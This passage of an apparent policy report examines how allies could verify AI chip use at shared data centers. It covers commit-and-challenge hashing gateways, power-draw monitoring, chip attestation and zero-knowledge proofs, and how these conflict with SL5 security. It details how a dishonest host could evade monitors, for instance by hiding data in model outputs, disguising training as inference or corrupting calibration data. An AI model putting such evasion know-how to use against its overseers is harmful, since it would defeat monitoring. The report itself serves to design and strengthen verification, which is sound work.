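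Cost estimates for verifying chip locations are fairly encouraging. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would be relatively cheap, and Infobae reports that CSET also found delay-based checks the cheapest option. However, Reuters expects Nvidia to face new compliance costs (*Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, published in The Standard).

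Objections about surveillance are harder to dismiss. In a Dataquest article, *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the technology trade association ITI said that allies were already uneasy about American technology and that a provision for "workload verification methods" would make this worse. The June version of the bill doesn't contain that phrase, but it lets the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip. Foreign governments could reasonably see this record as giving the United States a detailed picture of their AI industries.

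Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that location reveals too little to be useful, because a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Location alone doesn't show whom a chip serves, but a government may still want to know that the chip is in Singapore.

Buyers could also benefit from these checks. The June version calls for the Commerce Department to consider looser export rules for chips that have them, and O'Gara and colleagues think reliable location reports could reduce the pressure to extend export controls to more countries. Allies might object less if the United States agreed to similar checks on its own chips.

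## How can allies check what the chips are doing without seeing the work itself?

An ally that knows how many chips a site has and where they are still can't tell whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The host can provide evidence in four main ways. It can let a sealed facility repeat random samples of the work, let the ally measure the chips' electricity use, have the chips sign reports about what they run, or prove mathematically that it ran a particular computation.

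An ally needs to check that the declared work is what the host says it is, and that the chips did nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates these two checks. A method can be very good at one and nearly useless for the other.

### Repeating a sample of the work

In a commit-and-challenge scheme, the host hands over hashes of its data as the work happens, and the verifier later asks to have some of that data checked. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a "Secure Gateway Device" for this, to sit on every link between the cluster and the outside world. They had in mind a site that serves a language model to outside customers. It would work like this:

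1. The host and the verifier generate random numbers together. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side controls the result.
2. When a packet of data arrives, the device overwrites the parts of its header that a sender can choose freely, such as port numbers. Otherwise the host could hide messages there.
3. The device holds packets for a few milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message.
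4. It hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends only the hashes to the verifier, over a separate optical fiber. A splitter on that fiber gives the host a copy of the light, so the host can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
5. The host stores the original data, with a record of which prompts and answers belong to each hash.
6. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The host sends the matching prompts and answers to the verification facility.
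7. The facility runs the model on those prompts again, rebuilds the packets and hashes them. It tells the verifier only whether everything matched.

Each side can watch what the other's equipment sends, so they don't need a processor that both trust. This helps because no known inspection technique can reliably rule out a hidden circuit planted by a capable state.

The verifier ends up with a large collection of hashes and a few verdicts. It could probably also estimate the site's traffic from how fast the hashes arrive. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could recover that token by hashing all 200,000 or so tokens that a model might produce and finding the match. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing about 100 packets together.

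The cost looks modest. For a site with 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, the host would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a site. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes that every token travels in its own packet with 200 bytes of formatting. Building a demonstration device should cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Neither figure includes the verification facility, whose building, guards and hardware both sides would have to agree on.

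Nobody has built the device yet. The researchers' software simulation handled 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 gigabits. Stock exchanges already use similar hardware at such speeds to keep tamper-resistant records of trades, so speed is probably not the main obstacle.

A training run may exchange very little data with the outside world, so inspectors need a different record of it. Ansari describes a proposal in which firmware on the chips regularly hashes the model's weights. Inspectors pick some of these snapshots, and the host must show the data and settings that lead from one to the next. The facility then repeats that stretch of training, much as an operator would when looking for sabotage. For a leading model, the facility would need enough accelerators to hold all the weights, and Ansari thinks the method still needs research.

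### Why honest work doesn't repeat exactly

The rounding differences that affect training also affect a model's answers. A server handles many customers' requests in one batch, and a different batch size can change the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. The differences are usually too small to matter, but when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

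The facility can avoid this problem by feeding the original answer back into the model one token at a time. At each step, it checks whether the recorded token was a plausible choice, given the same random numbers. Engineers set the limit on acceptable differences by repeating a lot of honest work, measuring how much the results differ, and choosing a value that honest work rarely exceeds. A looser limit produces fewer false accusations but leaves more room for hidden messages.

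Even a fairly tight limit lets a host hide a surprising amount of data in its answers. Cankaya and colleagues use an estimate from *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that, with the limit set to produce one false alarm in 10,000, a host could still hide about 0.1 bits in each token, out of a maximum of 17. In the worst case, where the host uses this full capacity in every answer, a site with 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens per second could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in under three days.

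A better solution is to make the work exactly repeatable. Many systems already give identical results on the same hardware with the same software and batch size. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released software meant to give identical results at any batch size, with little loss of speed. The host would have to log the software versions, batches and random numbers, and the facility would need either the same type of chip or a program that imitates it exactly. An agreement between allies could reasonably require repeatability from the start, since it makes every later check simpler.

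### How many samples are enough?

If a share f of the host's recorded segments is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false segment is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

This is the formula for sampling a delivery of chips, and again the total number of segments hardly matters.

| Share of segments that are false | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
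| 0.1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% |

The table assumes that checking a false segment always reveals it. If it does so only half the time, and 1 percent of segments are false, the chance of catching at least one with 300 checks drops from 95 to 78 percent. The verifier then needs about 600 checks to get back to 95 percent.

Whether 1 percent is a sensible target depends on the agreement. At the earlier example site with 100,000 accelerators, 1 percent of a year's work is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. That is well below the 10^26 threshold for extra scrutiny, so 300 checks a year would be enough for an ally that cares only about runs that large. A run of 10^24 operations would be 0.08 percent of the year's work, and finding it with the same confidence would require about 3,800 checks.

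The verifier can only sample what the host has recorded, though, and hidden work leaves no hash until its results leave the site. Cankaya and colleagues therefore concentrate on stopping those results at the gateway, and expect only small leaks to remain once the work is exactly repeatable. For example, a host could fake hardware failures and encode a message in where the answers break off, but this would carry only about 1 kilobit a day. That is far too little to steal a model but enough to answer a few yes-or-no questions. Someone could also carry a drive out of the building, so the scheme depends on guards and searches too.

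The other remedy is to account for the chips' time. The facility can measure how long each sampled job takes, and the verifier can use those times to estimate the total for all the declared work. If the declared work accounts for only 70 percent of the site's capacity, the host has to explain the rest. Some of it will be idle time, which a power meter could help confirm.

### What the power supply reveals

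Training and inference (running a finished model) draw power in different patterns. In a training step, a chip runs the model forward, works backward to calculate how the weights should change, and then updates them. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so power dips briefly. Inference only runs the model forward. A sensor clamped around the power cable can record these patterns without relying on the host's software.

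In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current of one Nvidia H200 GPU while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Using five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models it hadn't seen.

They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. The classifier caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time, even when it had no examples of that disguise. The fourth mixed inference with short bursts of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small add-on to the model. The classifier caught this between 48 and 88 percent of the time, or at least 98 percent with an extra rule that checked for the dip in power. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

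A classifier of this kind may fail on work unlike its examples. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead tested a verifier that records the host's declared work and treats anything else as suspicious, so it doesn't need to predict how a host might cheat. The test was run in November, again on a single H200.

The experiment used 23.4 hours of recordings and one small model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was idling, reading prompts and generating answers. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to recordings of this work alone, then set a threshold that 5 percent of a second set of such recordings exceeded. The monitor scored the current in five-second windows and raised an alarm when three out of five windows exceeded the threshold. The disguises included alternating training with inference, running both at once, varying the timing of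 the training steps and lowering the chip's power limit.

| What the GPU was doing | Result |
|---|---|
| Disguised training, scored window by window | At least 99.9% of windows flagged |
| 188 bursts of training hidden among declared inference, from 5 seconds to 4 minutes long | All detected, typically after 3 seconds |
| Idling for 8.35 hours | 1 false alarm |
| Generating answers for 28 minutes | No false alarms |
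| Undeclared work unrelated to AI | In alarm 99.8% of the time |

These are impressive results for one chip, but the false-alarm rate is very uncertain. The GPU spent less than half an hour of the final test on declared inference, so the true rate could be as high as six false alarms an hour. Even the observed rate, one every 8.8 hours, would mean about 11,000 false alarms an hour at a site with 100,000 monitored chips. A verifier would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising alarms at the same time. That might work for a large training run, which keeps thousands of chips busy at once, but nobody has tested it.

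The monitor also depends on trustworthy recordings, but the host controls the chip while the verifier makes them. Some mistakes in the recordings are easy to notice, as when Kimpson left out idling and the monitor raised alarms during nearly all the idle time. Deliberate corruption is harder to spot. The second set of recordings contained 340 windows, and adding 18 windows of training to it raised the threshold so much that the monitor missed every window of the hardest case, in which training and inference ran side by side. The monitor still caught ordinary training and raised no extra alarms, so a simple test would have suggested that it was working.

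Kimpson advises watching the host while making the recordings, spreading them over several days, and testing the monitor with disguised training that closely resembles the declared work. The advice to use several days comes from a smaller test, in which a monitor that relied on recordings from a single session flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days.

He also tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One labeled all prompt reading as training, and the other missed all of the training in the hardest case. These errors occurred even though both groups used the same type of GPU, so a classifier that works in one laboratory may not work in another organization's data center.

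### One meter for the whole building

Putting a probe on every chip would mean installing and protecting a lot of equipment. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, examined whether one meter on the building's power supply could be enough. The meter would be used to look for the power swings of synchronized training, which repeat about once a second. Their timing drifts when chips overheat or network links slow down, so the researchers used a method from sonar that tracks a drifting signal.

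In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Two meter readings per second were enough. Varying the amount of work in each step by extreme amounts was the only one of eight disguises that worked. It hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 percent of these runs. In small experiments, training this way also took 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result.

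This is encouraging, but all the power data was simulated, and other work with a regular rhythm can set off the same alarm. The method also conflicts with protecting the grid, because batteries and scheduling software that smooth out a site's power swings would weaken the signal it relies on. The verifier could avoid the batteries' effect by putting the meter between them and the chips, but software that shifts the jobs themselves would be harder to work around.

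### Can power show how much work ran?

Knowing the type of work isn't enough if the agreement limits the size of a training run. The energy that a chip uses over some period is roughly

E = r × C + E₀

where C is the number of operations, r the energy per operation and E₀ the energy used for everything else. If r were constant, an ally could read C straight off the meter. But Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that on Nvidia's older A100 it ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules, a factor of 25. Most of the difference came from the number format, since 32-bit arithmetic takes much more energy than 8-bit.

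A dishonest host can exploit this. Suppose it declares 16-bit work that fills 42 percent of the chip's capacity. Such work can cost anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation, depending partly on the numbers being multiplied, so the verifier has to allow for the higher figure. The host arranges for its work to cost the lower one and spends the difference on hidden 8-bit operations, which need only about 0.51 picojoules each. Savings on overhead pay for a few more. In the worst case, the hidden work comes to 116 percent of what the whole chip could have done in 16-bit arithmetic. (It can exceed 100 percent because the chip does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast.)

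That figure is an upper bound, and a host may not be able to get all of these savings at once. Still, a schedule the researchers constructed hid at least 41 percent, so a power meter alone is a poor way to enforce a limit on training.

It is much more useful when combined with recomputation. If the verifier can repeat the declared work under the same conditions and measure the resources it actually uses, the bound falls to 5.9 percent of peak capacity in the best case. If the A100 result carries over to the site with 100,000 accelerators, that share would still be enough for a run of 10^26 operations in about six and a half months. An ally could accept that if it had other ways to notice the run before it finished.

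### Reports from the chips themselves

Attestation already lets a chip sign a statement of what software it has loaded, but knowing the software reveals little about the purpose of the work. The same program can serve a language model to students or weapons designers, and a training program doesn't change when a company swaps public text for military data. Either way, the program's hash would match the approved version.

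A more detailed report could include hashes of the model, the training data and the settings. The ally would still see only hashes, so someone at the verification facility would have to open the files and confirm that they contain what the host claims. According to Ansari, such a system might eventually show that a particular safety test produced a particular result, that training left out a banned dataset, or that a run stayed below a size limit. The claim about the dataset is the hardest to prove because the host could have used the banned data on a chip that didn't report, so it would need to account for all of its chips' time. Ansari cites an assessment that such detailed checks are not yet possible without looking directly at the customer's code or data.

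Chips also measure their own activity. Nvidia's H100, for example, has counters for operations, memory use, network traffic and power. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on readings like these, taken once a second from nine types of GPU. It was right about 98 percent of the time on average, but caught only 43 percent of the best-disguised training. Collecting the readings adds no overhead, but the host's own software collects them, so a dishonest host could replay old readings while the chip does something else.

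To prevent this, chipmakers could build a tamper-resistant meter into the chip, or put the chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough sites have the new chips. Nobody has published how much the second processor would slow the first. An ally can't rely on a signed report if someone has extracted the signing key, as attackers have already done with some server processors. An ally that distrusts the host should treat today's chip reports as supporting evidence at most.

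### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A host could prove that a model with a certain fingerprint produced a certain answer while keeping the model secret. The ally wouldn't have to trust the chipmaker or agree on a sealed facility, because the proof relies only on mathematics and standard cryptographic assumptions.

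Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how such proofs work for language models. The host first commits to the model's weights, then rewrites each calculation as equations between whole numbers. Many of these equations are claims that a very long sum has a certain value. To check one, the verifier sends random challenges, and each answer halves the number of terms left to check, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. A host that had cheated would almost certainly give a wrong answer in at least one round. For functions that are awkward to write as sums, the host shows that each result appears in an agreed table. Finally, the host shows that the numbers it used are consistent with the weights it committed to.

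Checking a proof usually takes somewhere between milliseconds and seconds. Producing one is much slower.

| What the host proves | Size of model | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| It processed a text of 2,048 tokens correctly | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds on one A100 |
| It carried out one step of LoRA training correctly | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds on one A100, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself |
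| It generated text correctly | 31 billion | 53 tokens per second on one H100 |

The last row comes from a company's blog post that nobody has reviewed. The claimed speed per token is about 20 times that in the first row, and for a larger model, so the result would be a big advance if it is correct.

Even at 53 tokens per second per H100, proving all of the 200 million tokens that the site in the storage estimate produces each second would take nearly 4 million H100s. Proving a sample is far more realistic, since one A100 could produce 300 proofs in less than three days at the speed in the first row. A host could therefore use proofs for its random checks instead of sending the data to a facility, at least for a small model.

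Leading models are much larger, and memory could become a limit before time does. Xia and colleagues found that proving one training step for a 13-billion-parameter model needed more than 40 gigabytes of memory, the capacity of the smaller A100. Some of the work doesn't grow with the length of the text. Checking the fixed weights took around 12 seconds whether the input had 64 tokens or 2,048.

Current proofs cover a version of the model converted to whole numbers. If the host serves customers with a different version, the proof doesn't cover the answers they received. Kimpson, Baker and Graham cite research showing that a host can pass such a check with little computation by using a "hollow" model, so an ally also needs evidence that the model in the proof is the one actually in use. A valid proof that one chip answered a question correctly also doesn't show what other chips were doing.

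### Combining the methods

| | Commit and challenge | Power and current sensing | Reports from the chip | Zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Traffic, or snapshots of training | Electricity used by a chip or a building | Software loaded, and possibly operations and data | Whether a stated computation is correct |
| Who holds the data | Host keeps the originals, verifier keeps the hashes | Verifier, from its own sensor | Host, with signed summaries for the verifier | Host |
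| What the verifier learns | Whether the samples match | Type of work, and very roughly how much | Which approved program ran | That the statement is true |
| Main weakness | Work that leaves no record | False alarms and corrupted recordings | Same software for different purposes, stolen keys | Cost, and silence about other work |
| Maturity | Detailed design, not yet built | Tests on single chips, simulations of whole sites | Basic attestation in use, workload reports still research | Works for small models |

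*Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues for combining six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It uses recomputation to analyze what the taps and sensors record. A complete version of any one layer could in principle verify an agreement, but each has weak points, and a cheating host would have to get past all six.

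The benefit is large if the layers fail independently. If each of three layers misses a violation one time in five, all three will miss it once in 125 times, or 0.8 percent of the time. But if there is also a 5 percent chance that the host has found a trick that defeats all three, the overall chance of missing the violation rises to almost 6 percent, mostly because of the shared weakness.

The technical methods share weaknesses. A power meter gives a useful limit on hidden work only if recomputation has confirmed the declared work, and both would fail if the host had corrupted the verification facility. This makes the layers that rely on people more valuable. A large secret training run needs engineers, and one of them could report it even if a power classifier missed it. Whistleblower programs and interviews need no new technology, whereas, according to the paper, hosts will probably be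 able to get around the technical layers until there has been substantial progress. How well the human layers work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Allies may find these layers easier to arrange than rivals would, since a host is more likely to let a friendly government talk to its engineers.

Combining methods also reduces the number of checks needed. Suppose undeclared work takes up 1 percent of a month, but half of the hour in which the power meter raised an alarm. To have a 95 percent chance of finding it, the verifier would need about 300 random checks across the month, but only five within that hour.

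## Does letting allies check make the site easier to attack?

Letting allies check can make the site easier to attack, because any meter, report or visitor that gives an ally information could also give it to a spy or saboteur. The added risk depends mostly on what the ally wants to know. Counting chips requires little access to the secure rooms, but checking a training run requires a place where copies of the model can be read.

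### Where the rules collide

The draft SL5 standard has rules against outside connections and against signals that leak through the power line, set out in its pages *Boundary Protection* and *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*. But a verifier needs reports to leave the site, and its power meter is meant to read such signals.

Encryption between accelerators causes a similar problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a network tap is useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the host shares the key.

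| What the SL5 draft requires | What an ally's check needs | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|
| No outside connections | Reports that leave the site | A short message on paper |
| No readable signals on the power line | Power readings | Averages from outside, detailed readings kept inside |
| Encrypted traffic between chips | Traffic that someone can check | Old keys released for sampled traffic only |
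| No cameras or wireless devices in secure rooms | Evidence that nobody has moved the chips | Wired sensors inside, cameras at outer doors |
| An escort for anyone without top-level screening | Visits by foreign inspectors | Short escorted visits |

### Equipment from another state

A monitoring device could contain a hidden radio, or a circuit that damages the equipment around it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that all parties use the same simple, open design, oversee its manufacture, scan the finished devices and take a random sample apart.

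Suppose a site needs 700 power meters. The parties buy 1,200, and the host picks 300 at random to destroy in a laboratory. If someone has altered 12 of the 1,200, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 97 percent. If someone has altered only one, the chance is 25 percent. Both figures assume that the laboratory recognizes an altered meter. At $500 each, the destroyed meters would cost $150,000, so the parties could easily afford to test more.

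Testing AI chips this way is much harder. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, which technicians have to remove one at a time and scan under an electron microscope. They can save time by examining a different layer on each of many copies, but that destroys a lot of expensive chips.

An open design also helps anyone looking for a weakness in it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests publishing some details of the verification system and keeping others confidential. A host is unlikely to accept secret features in a foreign device, so the confidential part would probably have to be how the ally analyzes the readings.

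The host should also limit what a bad device could do. Without a network connection, a meter can't easily send data out, and its maker can't easily send a command to hundreds of meters at once. Hidden timers could still trigger them all together, so it's safest to use devices that can't do much damage, such as a sensor clamped around a cable, which doesn't interrupt the current if it breaks.

The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed for sites with outside customers is riskier in this respect. It holds and rewrites every packet, so traffic stops if it fails. It also usually sits where the host has already decrypted the traffic. The design doesn't limit hidden messages coming into the site, and these could help a saboteur. An SL5 site has no outside customers and could do without this gateway.

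### Reports and records

Even a one-way link counts as an outside connection under a strict reading of the SL5 draft. If an agreement allows one, a passive optical splitter can give the host a copy of everything the verifier receives, and it has no software for an intruder to change. But the host sees the data only as it leaves, and hashes look like random numbers, so a spy could replace one with a stolen encryption key of the same length. Computing each hash on two separate machines, and releasing it only if they agree, would stop this unless the spy controlled both.

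Detailed records would show a saboteur which racks work together. An up-to-date report could also reveal whether an attack had worked. If the reported number of running chips fell by 8,000 the day after a saboteur tampered with a pump, the saboteur would know to try the same attack elsewhere.

Delaying and rounding the figures reduces this risk, but an ally who gets a report a month late will learn of a week-long training run only after it has ended. The host could commit to its records by sending a hash of them immediately, and send the readable figures later.

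Keeping the records in the host country protects them from breaches abroad, but the ally then relies on the host to preserve them. Hashes can reveal that a record was changed, but they can't recover it if it is deleted, so the agreement should treat a missing record as a failed check.

The archive is also a target. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests encrypting it and, if there are no discrepancies, deleting most of it after a short time, perhaps days. The verifier could choose a random sample of the hashes, and the host would keep only the matching data for longer.

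### Inspectors and partners' networks

A foreign agency could recruit an inspector as it could an employee. Arms control has long relied on continuous escorts to keep inspectors from touching equipment. Inspectors can still remember the layout of whatever they see, so visits should keep to the server halls where possible. Sending the same few inspectors each time limits how many outsiders know the site, but it gives the foreign agency a short list of people to approach. Scher and colleagues expect that better tamper-resistant features in chips will eventually reduce the number of inspections.

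The host has even less control over an ally's computers. If two partners each have a 5 percent chance of a serious breach in a given year, and the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is almost 10 percent. Encrypting the reports in transit doesn't help once a partner has decrypted them. The most reliable remedy is to send so little information that a breach would do little harm, but this also limits what the partner can check.

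An intruder in a partner's network could also send the host a forged complaint or a forged request for an urgent inspection. The host should confirm unusual requests in person, and no message from a partner should be able to stop the machines automatically.

### Who has to trust whom?

The host and the verifier both have to trust a monitoring device, as with radiation detectors for nuclear warheads. If several allies share a site, they also need protection from one another. For example, one partner's inspector could learn about another partner's models.

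Buying equipment from a neutral country doesn't fully solve the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats much of the hardware in a jointly trusted data center as suspect by default, because anyone from the chip designer to the memory manufacturer could have planted a back door. Building mutual confidence in it might take years of collaboration. Open-source processors are easier to inspect but much slower than leading AI chips. The paper leaves open whether several layers of ordinary security could be enough even if the AI chips themselves are insecure.

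The splitters in Cankaya and colleagues' gateway design avoid this problem for hashes, which both sides can compute and compare. But a facility that repeats AI work has to read the models.

For that facility, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes having the verifier supply and operate the computers while the host controls the surrounding room, blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave and limits what information gets out. Running the same calculation on equipment from different suppliers could also reveal a back door in only one supplier's equipment. Bribery could still defeat these precautions, but a host already accepts that risk in its own data centers.

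A third-party inspectorate might reassure the host that nobody is there to steal for a competitor. But it would take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence capabilities. One compromise is for an ally's verification office to hire citizens of third countries for sensitive jobs such as interviewing staff.

### What should an alarm trigger?

A failed meter should trigger a repair and a closer look at other evidence from the same racks. It shouldn't shut down the chips, because then anyone who could break a meter could also cause an outage.

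The danger is greater with "compliance-locked" chips, which won't run work that breaks the agreement. In one version, they slow down unless they receive regular permission to continue. A saboteur who blocked the permissions could disable the whole site without touching its power or cooling. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, and keeping backups of the chips that issue permissions. Leaving out the lock seems safer for allies who mainly want information.

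The paper suggests that when evidence is unclear, the verifier should first ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious area more closely. If necessary, it could ask for more intrusive checks, a temporary pause or partial penalties. This order is sensible, but a dishonest partner could invent suspicions to gain access that the agreement wouldn't normally allow. An intruder might also create a false alarm to cause a pause. The agreement should therefore require two independent kinds of evidence before any pause, and limit who can see the additional data.

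### An illustration with three allies

The following design is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented unless a source is given. Three allied countries share a 100-megawatt site with about 50,000 accelerators in 700 racks. One of the countries hosts the site, which is air-gapped and serves only the partners' own researchers.

The countries promise that each partner will receive an agreed number of accelerator-hours per quarter and that nobody will secretly train a model with more than 10^25 operations. If each chip achieves 40 percent of 10^15 operations per second, a training run of that size would take about six days on the whole site.

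The promise about computing time is easier to check. Harack and colleagues think agreements to pool resources can be verified today, because shared institutions usually give their members enough information to show that nobody is misusing the resources. They think the methods for verifying rules about a data center's computations, which the second promise relies on, need several more years of serious work.

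For every job, the host logs the owner, the racks, the start and end times, and hashes of the program, data and settings. Every ten minutes, it also saves and hashes a snapshot of each model in training. A clamp-on meter on each rack records its power draw once a second. The logs, snapshots and power readings all stay on the site.

The snapshots take up little space. If five large runs fill the site and each snapshot is 5 terabytes, two weeks of snapshots come to about 50 petabytes. Storing them would cost less than €1 million at the drive price in Cankaya and colleagues' storage estimate. But the snapshots are also thousands of extra copies of the models, so the host has to encrypt them and keep them inside the weight enclave.

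Each day, the host combines the day's hashes into one and prints it on a sheet of paper, along with whether at least 49,000 accelerators were working on the same date a month earlier. An officer checks the sheet and carries it to a computer outside the secure area. The sheet holds less than a kilobyte, so at one sheet a day, even a model compressed to 10 gigabytes would take over 27,000 years to leave this way. An encryption key would fit on a single sheet, which is why two machines have to compute the hash independently.

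Each partner already knows how many hours its own jobs received. The sheet omits the site's total use because a partner could subtract its own hours from the total and learn how many hours the other two used together.

Once a week, all three countries contribute to a random number, which selects 24 ten-minute segments of work for the partners to check. Each segment's chance of selection is proportional to the accelerator time it used. The host keeps the data for the selected segments and can delete the rest after two weeks. This gives 312 samples a quarter. A run of 10^25 operations spread over a year would make up about 1.6 percent of the work. If the host recorded it as something else, the partners would have about a 99 percent chance of sampling at least one false segment in a quarter. They would have to detect work the host didn't record at all from the power meters, which would show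 racks listed as idle drawing too much power.

A sealed facility on the site repeats the samples and releases only "match" or "no match" for each. It has four racks, chosen at random from the same delivery as the site's own. Repeating ten minutes of a job that used 10,000 accelerators would take these racks nearly six hours. Even if every sample were that large, the racks could finish each quarter's samples in about 75 days. This assumes that four racks can exactly reproduce a calculation from a much larger cluster, which engineers would still have to demonstrate.

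Each quarter, two inspectors from each partner spend two days at the site under escort. They check the serial numbers and electronic identities of 300 randomly chosen chips, examine the seals, and remove ten of the meters for dissection. Spares from the original batch replace those meters.

**What happens in a dispute.** Cankaya and colleagues take a failure rate of one per 50,000 GPU-hours from one of Meta's training runs. At that rate, this site would have about 24 unexpected hardware failures a day, so an ordinary gap needs only a note in the log. A "no match" verdict, or 20 meters failing at once, starts the following process.

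| Time | What happens if the problem remains unexplained |
|---|---|
| Days 1 to 3 | The host explains, and the facility repeats the sample on another rack |
| Days 4 to 14 | The facility checks 50 more segments of the same job, and inspectors examine the racks |
| Days 15 to 30 | A commission with one member from each country reviews the evidence and may let two cleared engineers read the code |
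| After day 30 | If two members agree, the racks involved stop for up to a week |

Pausing the whole site would waste about $2.7 million a day at the rate used earlier for larger sites, so the commission should stop only the racks in question. The process is also slow enough that someone using 10,000 accelerators could finish a run of 10^25 operations in 29 days, before the commission could stop it. The partners would learn about the violation but might not be able to prevent it. That may be acceptable between close allies, but probably not if they fear the model itself would be dangerous.

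### Can an SL5 site accept foreign equipment?

In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) argues that an operator should treat the ability to prove what a data center is doing as part of its security. He proposes combining chip attestation with tamper-evident cameras and verifiable access controls, so a company could show from moment to moment that it was meeting its security requirements. The same records could support an international agreement.

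Some of the measures that let allies check the site also help protect it. A seal that shows an ally that nobody has moved a rack also alerts the operator to an intruder. Logs help both the ally and the operator investigate a bad result. A cap on outgoing data slows theft and makes it harder to send out the results of secret work, though it doesn't stop a host from using a secret model inside the site.

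But resisting sabotage and showing allies how the chips are used can require different versions of the same tool. Aarne wants third parties to have access to the cameras, which would let anyone who broke into a third party's network see the site. Aarne also says much of the technology exists only as a patchwork and lacks the precise standards an agreement would need.

Ammann and Dalrymple argue in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* that hardware could verify complex claims about AI without exposing sensitive information. They focus mainly on a different conflict, between wide access to AI and preventing misuse. Even if their approach kept every secret, a host would still have to ask whether the hardware could break something.

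The case for excluding foreign equipment is strongest for devices that can affect the machines. WilmerHale says data centers are attractive to foreign adversaries partly because outsiders can manipulate their control systems, and a badly designed monitoring system could give outsiders another system to manipulate. Thiergart and colleagues call for component checks that include screening the developers, and an ally might refuse to let the host investigate its engineers. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. If allied devices were already installed, the operator would have to approve or remove them in that time.

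An ally could still verify some things under a complete ban. The host could buy all the meters itself and let the ally choose at random which ones to install and which to take home and take apart. This would give the ally some assurance that the host hadn't altered the meters, and the host wouldn't have to install anything supplied by a foreign government. Together with paper reports and escorted counts, this would probably be enough to check the number of chips and each partner's computing time without weakening an SL5 site much.

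Checking the training itself is harder to reconcile with SL5, because the verification facility has to handle the models that the standard is meant to protect. The facility would need the same protection as the weight enclave, and the partners would have to let the host control everything that left the facility. If they refused, the host could keep its most sensitive models at a separate site and offer detailed checks only at the shared one. The partners would then have to decide whether to accept a site whose work they couldn't check.

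## What have governments and companies put in place so far?

Governments and companies have mostly produced drafts, voluntary guidance and agreements whose full terms are secret. None of the standards described here requires a private company to protect its site against an attack that a leading state makes a top priority. Where agreements call for reporting, the reports go mostly to Washington, and no published term appears to give an ally technical evidence of how chips in the United States are being used.

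### How secure are today's sites?

There seems to be no published, systematic test of leading AI sites, so assessments of their security depend on expert judgment. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most leading companies were moving from SL2 to SL3. About a year later, Rosen and Covino wrote in *After Mythos*, an IAPS memo, that highly capable states and criminals could exploit most frontier AI companies. They wrote it after Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model too good at hacking to release publicly. The memo doesn't use RAND's scale or give evidence for its claim about these companies, but a company that a crime syndicate could break into would fall short of SL3.

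The Institute for Security and Technology, the nonprofit that houses the SL5 Task Force, says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practices don't reach SL5. It thinks AI systems will probably automate AI research before companies reach that level, unless something changes. All these authors work on improving AI security, so they may stress the gap. Still, no leading company seems to claim its sites have reached SL5.

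In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) presented an industry view to a US House subcommittee in June. He directs the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He argued that advanced AI doesn't require new kinds of security practice, and that companies should build on familiar ones such as access controls, continuous monitoring and penetration testing, in which experts try to break in. We can't tell from this argument which attackers the industry's data centers could stop.

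A lack of reported sabotage is only weak evidence that none has happened. IAPS found that most AI companies had no duty to report security incidents. OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023, because it judged that the attacker had no connection to a foreign government.

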